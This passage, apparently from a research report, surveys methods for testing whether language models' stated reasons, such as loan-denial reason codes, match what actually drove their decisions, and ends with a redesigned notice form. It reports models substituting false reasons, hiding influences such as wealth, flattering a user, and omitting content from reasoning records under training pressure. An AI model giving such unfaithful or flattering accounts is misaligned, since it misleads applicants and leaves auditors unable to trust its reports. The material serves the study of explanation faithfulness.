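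The improvement of 12 answers might still be due to chance. Both formats explain the same 120 denials, so McNemar's test applies again, using the number of answers that changed in each direction. If 20 answers name the cause only with the list and 8 do so only in free text, the statistic is 5.1 and the improvement is probably real. If the numbers are 40 and 28, the statistic is 2.1 and chance could easily explain the improvement. A researcher should therefore publish the paired results as well as the totals.

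Removing the right code makes it impossible to name the cause, so the omission rate would be 100% for any model. The useful figure is the substitution rate, which is 75% (90 out of 120). The remaining 30 answers, all "other", are uninformative but not false.

With the right code on the list, at most 48 answers could have been substitutions. For at least 42 denials, the model therefore switched from the true reason to an unrelated one when the code was removed. It had been able to name the cause in those cases, so the shorter list probably caused the change. To rule out ordinary variation, the researcher could run the full list twice and count how many answers change.

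The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. If only 80 of the 120 flips were real, the free-text explanations might have named the cause in between 20 and 60 of those 80, so the true omission rate could be between 25% and 75%.

### Imposing the format before the decision

When a model fills in a form before it decides, the researcher has to run all 1,000 pairs again for each format, because the form may change the decisions and therefore which pairs flip. Suppose a rubric reduces the flips from 120 to 40, and the completed rubrics omit the loan's length in 30 of those 40. The omission rate is then 75%, compared with 50% for free text. To find the share of all pairs with an unreported influence, the researcher can multiply the share that flipped by the omission rate, much as Gema and colleagues did for unrecorded preferences. This gives 6% for free text (12% × 50%) and 3% for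 the rubric (4% × 75%). The rubric makes the explanations of the affected decisions less faithful but halves the number of applicants affected without being told. A lender could make the rubric look better or worse than free text by publishing only one of these figures.

Fixing the decision before imposing the format is the better way to test whether the format distorts reporting. This is somewhat artificial, though, because a model in a new conversation is explaining a decision it has no record of making. Imposing the format first is closer to how many real systems work, but it mixes the format's effect on the decision with its effect on the explanation.

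*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that only reasons written before an answer can help cause it, but that reasons written afterwards can still describe the cause accurately. In both designs, omission rates measure how accurately the reasons describe the cause. Testing whether a form shaped the decision requires a different method, such as editing the completed form.

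### Adding a false code and reordering the list

The researcher can also add a code that the application rules out. For example, the list could include "previous default with this lender" when every application states that the applicant has never borrowed from the lender. Any answer that includes this code is false, and the researcher doesn't need counterfactual pairs to show it.

If the model picks the false code in 18 of the 120 denials, the list has led the model to give a false reason in at least 15% of them, unless the model also invents defaults when it writes freely. The researcher should therefore also count invented defaults in its free-text explanations. The code must have only one meaning, unlike "credit history" in the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues.

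Reordering the list tests whether a code's position affects how often the model picks it. Suppose the model gives "length of loan" as the reason in 84 denials when that code comes first and in 60 when it comes last. The decisions are the same, so 24 answers, or 20% of the total, depend on the order of the list. If a denial has two real causes and the answer can give only one, either choice may be true, but a lender still wouldn't want the order of the list to determine which one the applicant hears.

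A position effect can also distort the main comparison. The list would beat free text by 84 to 60 if the right code were at the top, but the two would tie if it were at the bottom. Shuffling the codes for each application avoids this.

### Answers that mention everything

A model can get an omission rate of zero without giving any useful information. Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention whatever changed the decision. A model choosing from a closed list can do the same by ticking every code. This matters when formats differ in length, or when one allows a single reason and another allows nine.

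The solution is to look also at the pairs in which the edit made no difference. A good explanation should mention the loan's length more often when it mattered than when it didn't. Suppose the model also explains one decision from each of the 880 pairs that didn't flip:

| Format | Named when the decision flipped | Named when it didn't flip | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60 of 120 (50%) | 88 of 880 (10%) | 0.37 |
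| List with the right code | 72 of 120 (60%) | 440 of 880 (50%) | 0.07 |

The list still has the lower omission rate, but "length of loan" now tells the reader very little, because the model chooses it half the time anyway. The last column is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the decision flipped and whether the explanation named the factor:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

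Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of flipped pairs with and without a mention of the factor, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for unflipped pairs. Explanations that always mention everything can't achieve a positive correlation.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that the share of flips whose cause is named accounted for only 9% of the variation in explanations' scores on a more demanding correlation measure, while the simple correlation above accounted for 92%. Both correlations are sensitive to how common flips are, so a researcher should compare formats on the same pairs.

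They also propose asking each model for both brief and thorough explanations and recording the two mention rates for each. This shows how many unnecessary mentions a model needs to make to catch more of the real causes. A researcher could do the same with each format, for instance by allowing one, two and four codes, so that a short list doesn't score worse than a long essay only because it is short.

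A stated reason can be true even if the decision didn't depend on it. The loan's length, for example, may have counted against an applicant without being decisive. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can measure how far the edit moved them, not just whether the decision changed. In one of the Siegel team's examples, a model was almost certain that a passage left open whether a man was outdoors. Adding the word "greyish" to describe a building made the model 94% confident that the passage showed he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word.

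### Deciding whether an explanation names the cause

A program can read a code from a list, but free text needs a judge, usually another language model. The choice of judge can change the result, as it did in Young's tests with planted hints. Claude Sonnet 4 and a keyword search backed by a panel of models disagreed most about hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. The search and panel counted 97.3% of the texts as acknowledging the hint, while Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the search and panel counted an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, while the search accepted any mention of it. The choice of judge also changed how the models ranked, and OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth place under the search and panel to third under Claude.

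In the loan example, a lenient judge might count 80 of the free-text answers as mentioning the loan's length, instead of 60. Free text would then score higher than the list's 72, although no answer had changed. The researcher can reduce this problem by having the judge translate each free-text answer into the nearest code, with "none" as an option, without being told which factor was edited. People should check a sample of the translations, and the researcher should report results from more than one judge.

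The judge that Arcuschin's team used agreed with human readers 84% of the time and tended to count factors as cited when people didn't. The team also tested its whole procedure by telling a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated openly. A researcher comparing formats could calibrate their own test in the same way.

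### Comparing claimed and actual influence

Omission rates deal with one factor at a time. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare all the factors, or "concepts", in a question at once. For each concept, they calculate how much it influenced the answers and how often the explanations cited it as an influence.

To measure a concept's actual influence, they have a helper model change or remove it, collect 50 answers to each version of the question, and see how far the mix of answers shifts:

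$$\text{actual influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{y} P_j(y)\,\ln\frac{P_j(y)}{P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question, and $P_j(y)$ is its probability after edit $j$. If a model denies a loan 50% of the time before an edit and 80% afterwards, the influence is 0.19. If the probabilities stay the same, the influence is 0. The claimed influence is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between actual and claimed influence across the concepts. Since each question contains only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

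They scored three models, now old, on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is about ±0.3, so the ranking means little. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an influence of 0.64 and never appeared in the explanations, while the men's tasks had an influence of 0.03 and appeared in all of them.

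The researchers think GPT-4o's safety training made it cautious about wealth. If so, its explanation hid a precaution. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often, which is arguably worse. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's answers depended most on her mental state on arrival. Its explanations never mentioned that and always mentioned her vital signs, which affected its answers much less.

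To compare formats, a researcher could measure the actual influences once and the claimed influences separately for free text and for a list. This would show whether the list moves claims towards conventional reasons. But the correlation between actual and claimed influences ignores the overall level of claims. If a limit on the number of reasons halved how often the explanations cited each concept, the correlation would stay the same, but the omission rate would rise.

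Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the helper model sometimes makes mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. They suggest changing several concepts together, which would also help with the loan's length and monthly payment.

### Training a model so that its reasons are known

Researchers can also build a model whose reasons they already know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height or floor area, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 5,000 choices but not the weights.

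The researchers estimated the models' weights from new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models without this training gave weights almost unrelated to the ones in use, so common sense can't explain the result. After the models practiced reporting the weights of other characters, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Practice also improved their reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them.

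This design suits a comparison of formats because the main reason for each choice is easy to calculate. Once every attribute is on a scale from 0 to 1, an attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 90 and ceiling height a weight of 60. If the flats differ by 0.1 in floor area and 0.5 in ceiling height, the contributions are 9 and 30. Ceiling height is the main reason for this choice, although Macbeth generally cares more about floor area. A researcher could ask for the main reason once in free text and once as a choice from a list, and check both answers against the calculation. Plunkett and colleagues asked only for numerical weights, so they didn't make this comparison.

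A model trained this way may explain itself better or worse than an ordinary one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that the training also taught the models facts about themselves, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which they recall without observing their own decision process. The original researchers also leave this open. In that case, the models' stated reasons would still be accurate, but models might not be able to report influences they picked up in other ways.

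A model can also make good decisions without accurately reporting how it makes them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the training with an open model, Qwen3-32B. At an early stage, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those it was using. With further training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A format test on the early version would find poor explanations in every format, for reasons unrelated to format.

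### Testing the tests

When a model's reasons are known, researchers can also check a measure of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave models altered facts so that two of them would reach the same answer for different reasons. If one model believes Rihanna is a researcher and another believes she is a lawyer, both should say no when asked whether she is a singer. For the first model, a good measure should give the faithful explanation, that she is a researcher, a higher score than the unfaithful one, that she is a lawyer.

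None of the seven measures tested reliably beat chance across two models and four tasks. The best one, which rewords an explanation and checks whether the answer stays the same, beat chance in five of eight comparisons. A version of the counterfactual test that inserts random words never gave the faithful explanation the higher score.

That last result is less damning than it looks, because the test gives each explanation only a pass or a fail, both explanations usually get the same mark, and the study counts ties as failures. On one of the tasks, altering the facts also didn't seem to work. But measures with graded scores did better than pass-or-fail versions in every comparison, which is another reason to record changes in probability where possible. These results also suggest that a single counterfactual pair isn't enough to judge whether a particular explanation is faithful, even if 1,000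 pairs can show a difference between formats.

### Checking reasons against internal activity

All the tests so far, apart from training, use only a model's inputs and outputs. With access to the model itself, a researcher can check whether a stated reason corresponds to anything in its internal activity. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, extract the concepts from an explanation, test each one inside the model, and calculate the share that pass:

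$$F = \frac{\text{stated concepts that pass the internal test}}{\text{all stated concepts}}$$

In one set of tests, the models answered questions that require an intermediate step. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model would normally have to identify Ingmar Bergman first. If the model's explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers look for signs of him in the model's activity as it reads the question. When Gemma-2-27B answered such questions correctly, the researchers found the stated intermediate step 68.8% of the time. In the other cases, the model may have gone directly from the film to the country and added the director afterwards, or the method may have failed to detect the step.

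Finding a concept in a model's activity doesn't show that the model used it. The researchers therefore had models sort texts by topic, suppressed each stated concept internally, and checked whether this affected the model's confidence in its answer. On correctly sorted texts, Gemma-2-27B scored 74.0% for news articles and 53.0% for legal clauses. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, scored 86.6% and 94.8%.

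A closed list would suit this method well, because the researcher knows all the possible reasons in advance and could prepare an internal test for each one. If a model gave "credit history" as its reason and suppressing that concept had no effect, this would be good evidence of substitution. However, the method can't detect omission, since it tests only what the explanation contains. A notice that listed one minor true factor and left out the decisive one would score 100%. The method also needs examples labelled with each concept, and it works only for concepts that the researcher can locate in the model.

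Atkinson and colleagues estimated which parts of a model contributed to its decisions and which contributed to its reports about them, then compared the two patterns. This method doesn't depend on the content of the explanation. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. But all the accurate models shared one starting point and all the inaccurate ones shared another, so the method may partly be detecting some other difference between the starting points.

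### Accepted measures can rank explanations in opposite orders

Even without errors in the edits or the judging, two reasonable measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model with four factors, A to D. Its score for the decision is 20 when all four are present. They compare three explanations that each assign a number to every factor's importance. The table shows the top two factors in each explanation.

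| Top two factors | Error in predicting the effect of removing one factor | Score lost when only these two remain | Score lost when these two are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Lower numbers are better in the first two results columns, and higher numbers are better in the last. A different explanation scores best on each measure, as shown in bold, and every pair of measures ranks at least two of the explanations in opposite orders. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other single factor, so an explanation that puts A first predicts single changes perfectly. But with only A and B present, the score is just 1. The calculations are all correct, and the rankings differ because the factors interact and each measure tests a different claim about them.

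The paper describes such measures with one general formula:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega}\big[\ell_e(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and each $\omega$ is a comparison, such as the same application with one factor changed. The rule $\ell_e$ scores how well the model's response to that comparison fits the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form, which shows where they differ.

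Their framework covers importance scores and selected factors, not prose, but testing formats involves the same choices. The omission rate in the loan example is an average, based on comparing 24 months with 48 and counting an explanation as right if it names the loan's length. Comparing 24 months with 30 might produce few flips, and every bare code would count as wrong if the explanation also had to say the loan was too long.

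Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. For an applicant checking a credit notice for mistakes, the effect of changing one factor is probably the most useful measure, because a mistake usually affects one entry. A regulator who wants to know whether the notice accounts for most of the decision might instead keep only the stated factors and see whether the model still denies the loan. A two-code list could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, a lender could pick whichever measure favoured the form it already used.

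## How can a required format be designed so that the reasons stay true?

A lender that finds a gap between its stated and actual reasons can change the form, train the model to explain itself better, or switch to a model simple enough to read directly. It could also drop the form and let the model write freely, but it would lose some of the form's advantages.

### The case for fixed forms

A fixed form lets outsiders check the reasons in bulk, which is the best argument for using one. Agarwal and colleagues could compare hundreds of thousands of answers because every one used the same nine codes. If the models had written letters, the researchers would first have had to sort the letters into categories, and Young's tests with planted hints showed how much this sorting depends on the judge.

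A form also makes evasion harder. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested whether language models notice when the facts of a tax case contradict each other. It accepted only a dollar amount or "null" (meaning that the facts don't settle the answer), so a model couldn't hedge to hide whether it had noticed the problem. The drawback was that the researchers never saw the models' reasoning. Reason codes have a similar advantage, since "insufficient cash" is much easier to prove wrong than a letter about "your overall financial profile".

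Lawyers can review thirty standard phrases much more easily than thirty thousand letters, and applicants get a short explanation. In simple cases, codes seem to serve applicants well. Arunkumar V cites user studies of denials with a single reason, in which people reversed the decision as often with the help of codes as with explanations of what would have to change.

### The case for open reasons

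The strongest evidence for open-ended reasons comes from a survey of people. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. One group heard five issues and could name another, while a second group answered in their own words. The economy was on the list, and 58% of the first group chose it, while 35% of the second group named it. Only 8% of the first group named an issue that wasn't on the list, compared with 43% of the second.

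If the two groups were alike, about four in five people whose answer was missing from the list picked a listed one instead, though they didn't have to. Some may have needed the list to remind them of the economy, so we can't tell from the survey which answers were more faithful. But the results suggest that adding "other" to a closed list doesn't make it equivalent to an open question.

A model can also adapt open text to its reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues want language models to adjust their terms and level of detail to what a person already knows, but they also recommend fixed output structures as a safeguard. Both are possible if auditors get a fixed format, because they need to compare reasons across thousands of cases, and applicants get open text that gives the specific reason in their own case.

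### Design choices with some evidence behind them

One compromise is a code plus a free-text field, which hospitals have used for years with discouraging results. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied software that warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. To override a warning, a doctor had to pick a reason from a short list or choose "other" and explain. In 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often, they chose "other" alone 98 times and gave an explanation in only 18 of those entries. The doctors probably had reasons, because the researchers found a likely one in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 blanks.

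The listed reasons weren't reliable either. In 121 of the overrides the researchers judged appropriate, the doctor chose "will monitor as recommended", but only 43 of those patients got the monitoring.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals entered text in less than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". The most common code was "physician approved override", which hardly counts as a reason. Comments can still be valuable when people write them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors used them to give two reasons that weren't on the list: the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, or the doctor disagreed with the advice.

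Software can reject a blank field, and a language model can fill one in every time. The difficulty for a lender would therefore be different, because some of the model's entries would be false and somebody would have to read them.

A designer can also add "none of these fits" to the list of reasons and send every case where the model chooses it to a person. This works only if models choose it when no listed reason fits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos and added "none of the above". On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 60.6% of the time and GPT-4o 31.0%. When the list had no such option, the models almost never pointed out that the right answer was missing.

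Telling one model to check each option before answering raised its rate from 17.4% to 48.2%. But its answers grew from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by three points.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answer and told eleven newer models that they could reply "none". They still gave a wrong answer in 12% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. Plausible alternatives make the problem worse, according to *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), and almost every item on a list of reasons for denying credit is plausible. All these tests used factual questions, so a model asked for its own reasons may be better or worse at noticing that the right one is missing.

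The wording of this option also affects what a lender can learn from it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes an instruction to abstain when unsure from an instruction to abstain when no option is correct. On a reason form, abstaining under the first instruction would mean that the model can't identify its reason, while abstaining under the second would mean that the list needs a new entry.

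There is better evidence for letting the number of reasons vary, because asking for every reason improved the explanations in Arunkumar V's tests. But a model that can list everything might pad its explanation by doing so, as Qwen2.5-7B nearly did with the mortgage codes.

### Design choices that are still proposals

A form could require each reason to name a field in the application and its value. Software could then reject "credit history" when the application contains no credit data. This check would have caught the finance-tuned Llama model's error in the mortgage audit, and the same check could also catch many of the false complaints in Rastogi's experiment.

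A link to a real field doesn't prove that the field mattered, though. Claude Sonnet 4 could have linked its rejection of the janitor's loan to his reported income, which was a real field, even if income hadn't affected the decision. To check the link, the lender would have to change the field and run the model again. Some influences, such as an applicant's writing style, have no field to link to.

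Lenders could also revise the list whenever "other" becomes common, as the instructions for form C-1 already require. But a low rate of "other" doesn't show that the list is complete, because people in the voter survey seldom went off the list even when it lacked their answer. Lenders could better judge when to revise the list by regularly having the model explain a sample of decisions in free text. Pew Research Center describes a similar practice, in which survey researchers ask an open question first and build the list from the common answers. Each revision makes codes harder to compare from year to year, so lenders would need to record how old codes map to new ones.

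Finally, a lender could keep a fuller record for auditors and send the applicant only the notice. In Young's tests, models' reasoning often mentioned hints that their final answers left out, so the fuller record might contain causes that the notice lacks. But a lender might not want to keep evidence that contradicts its notices. If staff penalised the model for awkward reasoning, it might also leave more out of the record, as happened in the Gemini training run that Google reported in 2026.

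### Training models to give better reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning lets someone else predict what it would do in a slightly different case. In the main version, the model reasons through and answers a question containing a planted cue like those in Young's tests. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.

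When the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to admit the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The score combines two things:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies. A false alarm is an answer that it wrongly identifies as cue-driven. A model therefore can't score well by citing the cue every time.

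On logic questions, recall for gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The overall score rose by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model agrees with her before and after training, but after training it also writes that it would normally say it was wrong and will adjust its answer to her view. The training made the model more open about flattering the user but did not reduce the flattery. The equivalent in lending would be a model that still discriminates but discloses it, which an auditor could at least detect.

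The reward can also have the unwanted effect of teaching a model to follow cues more often. Hase and Potts found that this can happen when the method gives too much extra weight to cases in which the reasoning helps the simulator, which are mostly cases in which the cue changed the answer. A lender using this method would have to keep checking the model's decisions as well as its explanations.

They also compared training against four instructions given to Qwen3-235B. These told the model to reason exhaustively, to begin with general principles, to be faithful as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, or to prepare for a test in which a simulator would use its reasoning to predict its answer to a related question. The test instruction worked best, raising the score by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 for training. The faithfulness instruction also told the model to leave out nothing that mattered,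 but it helped less, so describing how someone will use the reasons seems to help more than asking for honesty.

The training has limits. When cues argued against an answer instead of for one, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. This might matter for credit denials, where the reasons all count against approval, although the cues in the study were artificial notes marking an option as wrong. Training on planted cues also didn't help models with more general changes to a question, nor did training on those changes help with planted cues. In another experiment, the cue appeared only in the related question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss. A model will have the same difficulty whenever it can't anticipate which factor someone will later change.

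### Does faithfulness carry over from one format to another?

A model that learns to explain itself faithfully in one format may also do so in others. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested this with two older models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models classified short texts and explained each classification by naming the decisive word, blanking it out, or editing the text to reverse the classification.

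To create training examples, the researchers replaced each word $w$ in a text with a blank and measured how much the model's confidence in its verdict $\hat{y}$ fell:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

The word with the largest fall became the model answer, so "hate" might explain why "I hate waking up early" is negative. The researchers scored an explanation as faithful if making the change it implied reversed the verdict. These are the 13-billion-parameter model's results for judging whether posts were positive or negative:

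| Style of explanation | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Edit the text | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 cases across both models, three tasks and three styles. The figures are low partly because the test changes only one word, which often isn't enough to reverse a verdict. Even the explanations built for training passed only about 30% to 44% of the time.

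The improvement also carried over between styles. Models that had practised naming the decisive word became better at blanking it out and at editing the text. Naming words was the only style whose improvement reliably carried over to new tasks, but the gains were small (7 and 4 percentage points in the examples reported).

Training the models to name words seems to have made the larger one worse at sorting news by topic. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in the models' accuracy, but their figures show the larger model's accuracy on this task falling from about 82% to 60%. A lender wouldn't accept a drop that large. The study supports the general idea that faithfulness can carry over between formats, but it didn't test reason codes or letters, so it doesn't show that faithfulness would carry over to a credit notice.

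### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that trying to explain opaque models is a mistake. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. And if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, nobody knows which cases it gets wrong.

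An explanation can predict every decision correctly and still give the wrong cause. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A simpler model based on race might reproduce many of its predictions, but "because you are Black" would not describe how the original model calculated them.

Rudin argues that opaque models are often not much more accurate than transparent ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, so accuracy is often not a good reason to use them. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules did about as well on records from a Florida county. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

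Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one. A defendant can check every input when there are only three rules.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies earn less from a model anyone can copy.

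Some critics reply that imperfect explanations are still useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that we rely on human experts whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgments. It cites a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with highlighted X-rays than with the opaque system alone. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* argues that explanations in terms of reasons can often be enough to judge whether a decision was justified, if they also track how the system behaves. Both are good defences of explanations as aids, but weaker defences of a credit notice, which must give the actual reasons to someone who can't test the system.

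Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree with much of Rudin's criticism but doubt that interpretable models can handle text and images well. They would ask whether a decision is justified instead of what caused it, much as an appeals court checks a judge's stated reasons without investigating the judge's true motives. That may be sensible for allocating donor organs, one of their examples. In lending, it would let a lender give a respectable justification for a decision made on other grounds, which the notice rules are supposed to prevent.

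The evidence from credit is mixed. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes from Blattner and Spiess's tests that some tools give reliable information even about complex models. It adds that such models could help lenders extend credit to people who are hard to assess with traditional models, a benefit to weigh against a less faithful notice.

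Rudin's argument is strongest for ordinary loan applications, which consist mostly of numbers and categories. But an interpretable model would not solve every problem with the form. Even with an easy-to-read scorecard, the stated reasons depend on the reference profile and on how many reasons fit on the notice. This problem disappears only when the model is small enough to print in full on the notice. A faithful reason may also be unfair. Under the three-rule model, "you are a man aged 19" would be a faithful reason, but US lenders are not allowed to use sex at all.

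### A poor form rewritten

Suppose a lender's language model decides on applications and then fills in this invented form. The right-hand column shows a better version.

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Choose exactly two reasons. | List every factor that was enough for a denial by itself, then any others that weighed heavily. Put the most important first. |
| Credit history; debt; insufficient cash; employment; other. | Late payments; no credit record; debt compared with income; account balances; length of loan; time in current job. |
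| "Other" needs no explanation. | Choose "none of these" and write the reason, or choose "cannot identify the reason". |
| Do not add comments. | After each reason, give the application field and its value. |
| Make sure the reasons support the decision. | A reviewer will change facts in some applications and use your reasons to predict the new decision. |

The original limit forces the model to omit a third reason, or to invent a second when it has only one. The new instruction is based on Arunkumar V's finding that models often give only some of the reasons available to them. Staff should check any notice with more than four reasons, since the extra ones may be padding.

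The new list has separate entries for late payments and a missing credit record, which "credit history" lumps together. It includes the length of the loan because, in this example, that reason kept appearing when the lender had the model explain a sample of denials in free text. Software should shuffle the entries so that their order doesn't favour one of them.

The two options that replace "other" separate cases where the list is faulty from cases where the model can't identify its reason. If the model chooses either one, a person should review the notice before it is sent, because the law requires a specific reason. Asking for the field and value lets software reject reasons that have no basis in the application and lets applicants spot errors.

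The last line of the original form encourages the model to rationalize. Its replacement is adapted from the most effective instruction in Hase and Potts's comparison. However, they tested that instruction on reasoning written before an answer, and their version also told the model to make its reasoning support the answer. The new line is true only if the lender carries out the reviews it mentions. Nobody has tested the rewritten form as a whole, so the lender should compare it with the original on the same denials before adopting it.

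For the German applicant from the opening section, the original form would probably produce "insufficient cash" and either "other" or the false "credit history". A correct answer on the new form would be "length of loan: 48 months" and "account balances: checking account, 0 to 200 Deutsche Mark".
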